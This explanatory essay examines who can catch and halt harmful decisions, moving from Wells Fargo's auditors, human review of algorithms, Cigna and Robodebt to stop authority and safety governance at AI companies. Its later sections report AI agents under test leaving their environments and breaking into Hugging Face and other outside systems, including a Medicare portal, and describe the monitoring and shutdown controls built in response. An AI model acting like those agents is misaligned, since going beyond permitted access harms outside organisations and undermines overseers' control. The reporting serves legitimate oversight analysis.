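The auditors' yearly assessments for 2013, 2014 and 2015 praised the retail division's risk management, controls and culture. According to another executive's testimony and a secretary's handwritten notes, Julian told a board committee in May 2015 that his auditors had found nothing systemic. After the scandal broke, he wrote in an email that he would like to say his department had tested for such activity in the retail division, but added, "I don't think we did."

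Julian argued that his department had properly used *business monitoring*, which means following reports about a part of the bank without testing its controls. He said this was standard practice while controls were changing. The OCC accepted that monitoring could be appropriate at such times, but not that it could replace testing for years. McLinko himself testified that monitoring could not determine whether the controls worked. To find out, the auditors could have drawn new branch accounts at random and checked whether the customers had agreed to them. If 2% of accounts lacked consent, a sample of 200 would have included at least one such account about 98% of the time.

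The missing findings also mattered for executives' pay. Julian sat, without a vote, on a committee that recommended whether to cut bonuses because of poor risk management. In 2016 the committee gave the retail division's executives the highest rating for managing risk and proposed cutting the pay of Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, by $9,100, or 4%. By then Julian had seen five formal criticisms from the OCC, a consultant's negative report and his own department's rating of "needs improvement". The OCC found no evidence that he raised any of them. Here too, receiving bad news made a person easier to penalise. The OCC did not fault Julian for the committee's recommendations in 2014 and 2015, because the record did not show that he knew of similar problems then.

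### The penalties and what became of them

The OCC charged Julian, McLinko and Russ Anderson in January 2020, more than three years after the misconduct became a national scandal. It ordered penalties against all three in January 2025, and they appealed to federal courts. The OCC (2025) settled with the two auditors that April, and its *Consent Order* (2025) ended Russ Anderson's case in October.

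| Former executive | Ordered in January 2025 | After settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Julian | $7 million | $100,000 |
| McLinko | $1.5 million | $50,000 |
| Russ Anderson | $10 million and a ban from banking | No fine and no ban |

All three also accepted orders on their future conduct. Russ Anderson must obey banking law and show her order to the head of any bank that employs her. Her settlement set aside the January decision and is explicitly not a ruling on the merits. Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reports that the auditors said they settled to avoid further legal costs. Because all three settled, no court decided whether the OCC was right about any of them.

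Russ Anderson's lawyers said the OCC finally understood its case had no merit, while the OCC said all its actions were justified. The retired administrative judge who heard the cases speculated that the agency didn't expect support from the appeals courts. Other executives had settled for much more, including the former chief executive, John Stumpf, who paid $17.5 million. The OCC collected more than $43 million in all. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) ended its 2018 action against the bank in March 2026, after the bank improved its governance and risk management.

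These cases make the fine look small, late and uncertain to an auditor deciding whether to challenge a powerful division. The auditors' final fines were less than 2% of the original total, and company insurance paid the defence lawyers. But the penalties went beyond fines. Russ Anderson lost her job, and the bank took back millions of dollars of her pay, according to the OCC. She also spent years fearing bankruptcy.

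### The four premises at Wells Fargo

The auditors could see a problem, but without testing the branches they couldn't tell how large it was or which controls had failed. The board relied on their reports and knew less than they did. Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer and a member of its board, testified that he couldn't recall Julian raising serious concerns with the board about sales misconduct before October 2016.

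The problem was harder to recognise than it looks in hindsight, but Julian appears to have recognised it. He said he began to understand that the misconduct was systemic after reading the first newspaper article. Russ Anderson still argues that 5,300 firings were not many for such a large bank. They come to about 0.18 a year per branch. But that figure includes only employees whom the bank caught and dismissed, and American Banker reports that executives took steps that kept the number down. If the bank caught one offender in ten, there would have been nearly two offenders a year per branch.

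Motive is the hardest premise to judge. Russ Anderson worked for the head of the division whose risks she was supposed to limit, and the OCC found that McLinko had failed to stay independent of that division. Julian, however, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee, much like the chief risk officers in Aebi and colleagues' study who reported directly to the board. In May 2015 an email among the bank's lawyers described him as under significant pressure from that committee and regulators not to be passive on the issue. His formal incentives therefore favoured a thorough audit. He may have been slow to contradict his own earlier reports, as Moore and colleagues' account of gradual compromise would predict, but there is no direct evidence of this.

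Only the board and senior management could abolish the sales goals. Julian, the chief auditor, argued that the directors already knew what he was accused of withholding. They had received other warnings, including the newspaper articles and a lawsuit by the Los Angeles City Attorney in May 2015, and left the goals in place. A frank audit report might therefore have changed nothing. But Julian told the directors that same May that he had found nothing systemic, which gave them a reason to discount the other warnings. The bank dropped the goals only after it had paid $190 million in penalties and its chief executive had faced questions in Congress.

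## People who review automated decisions

Someone who reviews automated decisions usually has less freedom than Wells Fargo's auditors, who could choose which parts of the bank to examine. A computer scores a job applicant, a loan or a benefit claim, and the reviewer accepts the result or overrules it. Legislators often require human review in the hope of catching the system's mistakes. The reviewer can fail through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

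### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made *solely* by computer, and others insist that officials keep the discretion to overrule one. The most demanding call for *meaningful* oversight by someone who understands the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues against all of them in four steps:

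1. The policies assume that a person can tell when an algorithm is wrong and will correct it.
2. The evidence suggests that people usually can't do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore protect the public very little, but they make faulty or controversial algorithms look safe enough to adopt.
4. When an algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

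Rules about solely automated decisions are the easiest to satisfy on paper. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, so a lender may try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm". The EU's highest court made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

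An unreliable reviewer can still be useful, which complicates Green's second step. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer who catches only 30 of these errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the 900 correct decisions reduces the total to 88. If she wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions, the total rises to 115. Whether she helps therefore depends on how often she is wrong when she intervenes, as well as on how many errors she misses.

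The claim that oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad algorithms is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe what the agencies would have bought without the rules. Some may have adopted the algorithms anyway to save money. Reviewers' working conditions are less in doubt. Green told the *Financial Times* that reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

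### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person working with an automated system can be blamed for an accident although she had little control over the machine. Blaming her protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. Elish notes that this can happen unintentionally or by design.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded there was too much water. They switched off backup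 pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting the reactor down, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. The control room's designers had also left the operators to guess at the most important fact about the reactor. The operators could override the machine, but this did harm because they couldn't see what was wrong.

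Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. A prosecutor later found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, but they also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly. A company that asks someone to watch a car drive itself for hours should expect their attention to wander and plan for it.

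Misplaced blame also affects future decisions. In the earlier example of a reviewer who could refuse a product, a bigger penalty can make her more careful, but only if she can tell a bad product from a good one. If she can't, a bigger penalty leads her to refuse at random or find another job. Meanwhile, the designers and managers who could prevent the harm have less reason to do so.

### Professionals who received fair and unfair advice

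The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether experienced professionals would correct a biased system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, a stand-in for doing a job. They also received some money, which grew, and decided how much to return to the lender, a stand-in for repaying a loan.

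The researchers used the results to build systems that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality, which made them less accurate (about 85% compared with 92%). The researchers didn't check either figure on separate data.

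In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They were randomly assigned to work alone (460 people), with a fair system (474) or with a generic one (477). Those working alone favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. Professionals using the generic system discriminated against women and Italians.

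The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much gender and nationality helped or hurt each applicant. The professionals still followed the generic system as readily as the fair one.

The reviewers didn't follow either system very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But reviewers can overrule a system often and still pass on its bias. If a system recommends the man in 1,000 pairs of equally good male and female applicants, and reviewers follow it 55% of the time, men get 550 jobs and women get 450.

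The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the advice, because their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant did. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation from either system than they did by using their own judgment. The experiment rewarded accuracy but not fairness, as many real hiring departments probably do. In follow-up interviews, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, but the 13 volunteers interviewed are too few to show how common this attitude is. The fuller account of the research, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), concludes that overseers often go along with a system's bias when it fits their organisation's norms.

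The professionals who said they preferred a type of applicant chose that type more often, and their preference had about the same influence whether they used a fair system, a generic one or none. Reviewers therefore bring their own biases to the decision, and these don't necessarily cancel out the system's.

An American experiment found a much stronger effect. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI systems, some of which preferred applicants of a particular race. People chose applicants of different races at similar rates when they worked alone or with an unbiased system. When the system favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. The researchers took the moderate level of bias from their earlier tests of three common AI systems, but the résumés were AI-generated,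 according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Simulation let the researchers control the bias, but it shows less about recruiters who may have to work with the person they choose.

The difference between 55% and 90% may come from the tasks. The European professionals chose between applicants with different grades and characteristics, and were paid for the result. People have fewer grounds for overriding the machine's advice when two applicants look more alike.

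### When a better system makes people check less

In Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior and a subordinate, better recommendations led the superior to check less. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, applied similar reasoning to recruiters advised by an AI system. A recruiter can accept the system's assessment of a candidate or assess the candidate herself. She makes that effort only if the system's advice leaves enough doubt to justify it.

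Suppose half of the candidates are good. Examining a candidate always reveals whether they are good, but the recruiter would only make the effort for a gain of at least a fifth of the value she places on a correct decision. She then examines a candidate only if relying on the system's output alone would leave more than a 20% chance of a mistake. The table applies Dell'Acqua's formulas to this example.

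| How often the system is right on its own | Candidates the recruiter examines | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 88% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 95% | 9% | 1.8% |

Raising the system's accuracy from 65% to 75% nearly triples the number of wrong decisions, because the recruiter stops examining many of the candidates. Beyond a certain accuracy, the system is good enough to make up for her lack of effort. The recruiter benefits from every improvement because the reduction in effort matters more to her than the added mistakes, but her employer may not benefit.

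Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a job that required maths skills. The applications came from an international survey of adults that had measured those skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter a high-quality system, a lower-quality one, a perfect one or none, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with the lower-quality system spent more time on each application and were less likely to accept its choice automatically. Dell'Acqua reports that they were also more accurate than those with the high-quality system, and that the more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

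The result about accuracy is weaker than it sounds. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique on his blog, calculated the share of correct decisions from the paper's results:

| Help the recruiter received | System's accuracy alone | Recruiter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Lower-quality system | 75% | 75.4% |
| High-quality system | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters using the two systems were about equally accurate, so the better system's advantage disappeared. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant, and only on a measure that took account of how confident recruiters were. Collins also points out that Dell'Acqua described the systems with different words as well as different numbers, saying that one had performed "very well" and the other "well". The wording may therefore have affected how hard people worked. Collins expects the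 findings on time and effort to hold up better than those on accuracy.

Collins draws the opposite lesson from the experiment, that the recruiters intervened too much. A recruiter who always accepted the better system's advice would have been right 85% of the time. Collins would remove recruiters from simple predictions of this kind. The table gives his view limited support. Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that a person who makes an effort finds the right answer, but these recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they worked alone.

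*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A reviewer who has only the form the system has already scored may add little except new mistakes, so she needs to know something the system doesn't, such as what the applicant said in an interview.

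### Approving an AI agent's requests

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, for example by writing and running software. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its user for permission before it changes a file or runs a command that could have side effects. A user may receive dozens of these requests in an afternoon. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users had approved 93% of them. The figure appeared in a post about *auto mode*, which lets a second AI model screen requests in place of the user.

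This figure doesn't measure how carefully the users were reading. Most requests are harmless, so a perfectly attentive user might approve even more than 93%. As with the lender's reviewer who overturned 2 recommendations in 1,000, the only way to tell whether users are attentive is to see how they respond to a bad request. Still, approving almost every request gives users a reason to stop reading carefully. If somebody has approved 500 requests and regretted none, checking the next one seems like a waste of time.

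Users seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it went wrong, which may be a better use of attention than approving every step. This works only if the user notices the problem in time, and an agent may delete a database before anyone interrupts it.

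### What the law requires and what reviewers do: Cigna

Cigna, the American insurer whose doctors refused claims in batches, illustrates Green's argument outside government. State law relied on doctors to catch unjustified refusals, and a doctor's signature allowed Cigna to treat a computer's list as a medical decision. The workload made a real review impossible. The doctor who signed 60,000 refusals in one month spent 1.2 seconds on each, or about 20 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 5,000 hours, a month's work for roughly 30 full-time doctors.

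Cigna disputes the reporting. Patients sued the company in a federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* allowed part of the case to go ahead. The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna had broken that promise by leaving the decision to an algorithm. The judge did not decide what Cigna's doctors had actually done.

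### How Robodebt got past its checks

Australia's government went further and removed people from most of the process. From 2015 it used a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on it. The tax office had only their income for the year. Robodebt divided that figure evenly among the 26 fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

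This method fails for anyone whose income changes during the year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and receives benefits for six months, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to owe money for all 13 unless she can find old payslips to prove otherwise.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such differences and could ask employers for missing details. Robodebt left that work to the recipients. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week, far more than staff could have examined in the old way. Collins's proposal to remove the human reviewer makes sense when the system is more accurate than the reviewer. Nobody had shown that Robodebt was, and a clerk with a payslip would have been more accurate.

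In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was not a lawful way to calculate these debts, but their advice was not binding. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the proposal put to ministers in 2015 did not mention that the law would need to change.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government departments, investigated the scheme in 2017. The report criticised how the departments treated people but did not challenge the scheme's legality. According to the Royal Commission, officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigators. An outside reviewer who relies on the people under review for documents can miss the most important one, as Wells Fargo's directors also did.

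People could also appeal to a tribunal, and in 2017 some tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Each ruling bound the department only in that person's case, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. An appeal by the department would have brought the question before a higher and more public body, but the department didn't appeal. It cancelled the debts of those who won and kept using averaging on everyone else. Appeals at Cigna were similarly limited and could affect at most one refusal in twenty.

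In November 2019, facing a case in the Federal Court, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. Many people had recognised the error in the previous five years, but those who could have stopped the whole scheme either had not heard about it or had a reason not to ask, because the government was counting on the savings.

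### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on human oversight of automated decisions. It classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to deal with the risks that technical safeguards can't remove.

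As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If the two people judge independently and each misses 20% of false matches, both will miss only 4% of them. If the second person sees the first one's answer and tends to agree, the figure may stay close to 20%.

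Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover much of what an overseer needs to see a problem, recognise it and act on it. But neither regulates her incentives, such as whether her employer pays her by the number of cases she clears or lets the system's manager decide her promotion. An organisation can also show that its staff know about automation bias without showing that they overcome it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that their system could lead them to discriminate.

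These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay gives regulators time to say what counts as effective oversight. Until the duties begin, companies in Europe can choose their own standard for most of these systems, subject to other laws such as discrimination and data protection law.

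### Whether better training and interfaces are enough

Many designers reply that oversight fails because organisations do it badly. Gaube and colleagues think it can work if an organisation assigns it deliberately, trains the right people and gives them time and useful information. They agree that people often miss errors or add new ones, and that poor design can leave reviewers responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. They set three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: a person can take over when the system fails, can detect its errors, or works with it so well that the two together do better than either alone.

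Some evidence suggests that preparation helps. Wilson and colleagues gave some participants an implicit association test before they screened résumés. The test measures how quickly people connect, for example, a race with high or low status. Those who took it first were 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes about a job. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* described this less precisely as a 13% drop in bias. A short test just before a task takes little effort, but the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through months of ordinary work.

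The evidence on whether a system's explanations help reviewers spot bad reasoning is more discouraging. Kasneci and Kasneci report that explanations do not reliably lead people to trust a system only as much as it deserves. They use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have independent reason to. Each satisfactory result makes people rely on the system more, while serious failures may be too rare to correct them. In the European experiment, reviewers were no less likely to follow the advice when the explanation plainly showed that an applicant was losing points for being a woman.

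Green considers the same reply and doubts that training and design can do enough. His doubt is easiest to support when errors are rare. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, and training doubles the share a reviewer catches from 30% to 60%. If she also wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions, about 20 of them, the total number of errors still rises from 10 to about 24. To reduce the total, she would have to overturn fewer than 6 of the 990 correct decisions. This calculation counts every error as equally bad. If a missed error could kill someone and a wrong intervention wastes only an hour, her review may still be worthwhile.

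Training also can't make up for time or guidance that the organisation withholds. Cigna's doctors were medically trained but could not judge a claim in 1.2 seconds. The lawyers who advised against Robodebt understood the law correctly, but the scheme went ahead. Interviewees in the European study asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a system and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. An employer could provide both, but it would first have to want reviewers to overrule some recommendations even when this costs money.

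Even a skilled reviewer can't detect some errors by looking at one case at a time. A recruiter who sees 12 pairs of applicants can't tell whether a system favours men, because the man in each pair might really have been better, but someone who looks at 10,000 decisions can. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from *systemic* oversight, in which people study combined results over days or weeks and change the system itself. Robodebt's error was systemic. A tribunal member could correct it for one person, but only someone with authority over the formula could correct it for the other recipients.

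## Who can stop a model inside an AI company

Many people saw that Robodebt was wrong, but few of them had authority over the whole scheme. AI companies can have the same problem with their own models. An employee may notice a model misbehaving in a test, but someone else has the power to halt the test, the training or the release. *Stop authority* is the power to halt a system or a release rather than only advise halting it. Companies describe part of this authority in a *safety framework*, their published rules on which risks require which safeguards before they train or release a model.

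### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set out who decides in an appendix to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

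A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". He or his designate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so a person who may want a release selects the people who might advise against it. The group must also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI did not name the members when it published these rules, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

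The group may still have considerable real authority. Its members probably know more about a model's test results than Altman does, and in Aghion and Tirole's economic model, a superior who hasn't studied a decision closely accepts the recommendation she is given. The group keeps this influence only while Altman has no strong reason to disagree.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees Altman's decisions. In 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent and able to delay a release, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions.

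### What the 2025 agreements added

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. When it restructured that company in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. In its agreements with them, OpenAI committed to maintaining the power of its safety committee, which can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model has passed the company's own thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Its chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board but can observe that board's meetings. On safety questions, the company's directors must put its mission ahead of shareholder returns. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, describes the California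 agreement as binding and says that the committee reviews each model's safety and security.

On paper, the committee has the strongest authority at OpenAI to stop a model, because its chair has some independence and can make a refusal binding. But it learns about the models largely from the managers it oversees, much like the bank risk committees that depended on the chief risk officer. Its explicit power to halt applies to releases, and a model can do harm before then, while the company is still testing it.

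OpenAI's later documents did not close that gap. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026 and written to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the 2025 appendix for decisions on deployment. Its risk procedures apply to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that the board's committee oversees decisions and that they "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so consulting the group is still optional.

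### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board had already used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days, while most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* notes that the dismissal put Microsoft's large investment in the company at risk. Microsoft had no vote on the board at the time, but it gained a non-voting observer's seat after Altman returned, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

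The directors had full formal authority, but the employees and investors could make using it too damaging. The crisis suggests that Kolter's committee would find it hard to stop something that employees and investors badly wanted. It doesn't show that the committee would fail, because holding back one model is a much smaller step than removing a chief executive, and staff might accept it more readily, especially if their own tests had provided the reason for it.

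### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 versions of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, but they didn't need approval from either. The officer in 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. His rank gave him standing that few risk officers have, but he was also partly responsible for building the models he judged.

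Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council approved the plan for dealing with a model that reached a dangerous level of ability. The framework did not name an individual who could refuse approval.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) object to giving such decisions to a committee, because that can leave no one responsible. They want each company to identify the person who is accountable for each decision and to record who challenged it beforehand. But a named person with little influence over the model can become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision that others made.

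### Safety staff who report to the head of research

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. The company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke's interim successor, Saachi Jain, reports to her. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He said the reorganization would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

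Chen's argument is reasonable, because a safety team that works beside the researchers can change how they train a model, while a team that first sees it a week before release can do little except object. But a single executive now has to weigh research progress against safety before a disagreement reaches anyone else. Claudia Russ Anderson was in a similar position at Wells Fargo, where she answered to the head of the retail division. Glaese's title at least covers both jobs, unlike the retail head's.

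The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, that July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The people in charge have changed often. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to other work in July 2024, and another senior official responsible for catastrophic risk stepped down in 2025. Whatever the reasons for these changes, someone new to the post has had less time to learn what a normal test result looks like.

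### Who knew about the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public in the following weeks. The table lists the dates relevant to the authority to stop a model.

| Incident | First sign inside the company | Next step |
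|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised network traffic at OpenAI | Engineers saw some of it in May | An audit in July revealed what it meant |
| Access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | OpenAI learned of it in August | OpenAI told Australia on 10 September |
| Access to outside organisations' systems during tests of Anthropic's models | The company's own transcripts recorded it from April | Anthropic found it in July, after OpenAI's announcement |

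OpenAI's engineers had a sign of the problem about two months before anyone understood it. Some of them could presumably have halted a test, but they didn't know they had a reason to. Stopping a test achieves little if the people who restart it don't know what went wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues also recount that OpenAI rebuilt an affected service and resumed its tests, and the same problem returned within days. Whoever approved the restart evidently had the authority to do so but didn't yet fully understand the cause.

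Anthropic's chief executive and board had the power to stop its tests, but from April until the company searched its test transcripts, they did not know they needed to. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth. Finding them reliably required searching the whole collection. If each incident filled one transcript, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had only a 3% chance of finding any of the four. Anthropic completed the search within weeks once it had a reason to look, so it could probably have done it earlier.

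The Medicare case raises a different problem. The Australian officials best placed to check and protect the portal had to wait for a warning until at least ten days, and possibly more than five weeks, after OpenAI first knew. OpenAI may have needed part of that time to confirm what had happened. But a possible victim can't respond until it is warned, and a company can give that warning before it finishes investigating.

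### Shorter response times

OpenAI has since made its monitoring much faster. When it replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment. People would have had ample time to intervene, as the breach of Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after that point. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also describes a real case in September, when the system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

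The replay is weak evidence because the system's builders already knew what had happened. The September case is stronger evidence because nobody staged it. But together the two cases show only that the system can catch the kinds of incidents OpenAI has recognised.

OpenAI also built what it calls a control room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control works through the machines that run the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. None of these times includes the decision to give the command. Suppose the person on duty takes 18 minutes to learn of a problem and then has to wait two hours for an executive's permission. Reducing the shutdown from ten minutes to 35 seconds would save less than ten minutes, while letting her stop the run herself would save two hours.

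Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. That is a substantial overhead for a company short of computing power, which suggests the change is more than a public gesture.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. They published a letter to the company's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and its advisory group, warning that the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking openly.

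Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to Scripps News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

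OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but they gave no details, saying that employment matters are private. They said that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement, in which they also agreed with the letter that AI models need to be kept open to monitoring.

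Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks, which fits either a company that enforces confidentiality strictly or one that uses it against critics. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. It did not, and in November it named METR among four outside evaluators with access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

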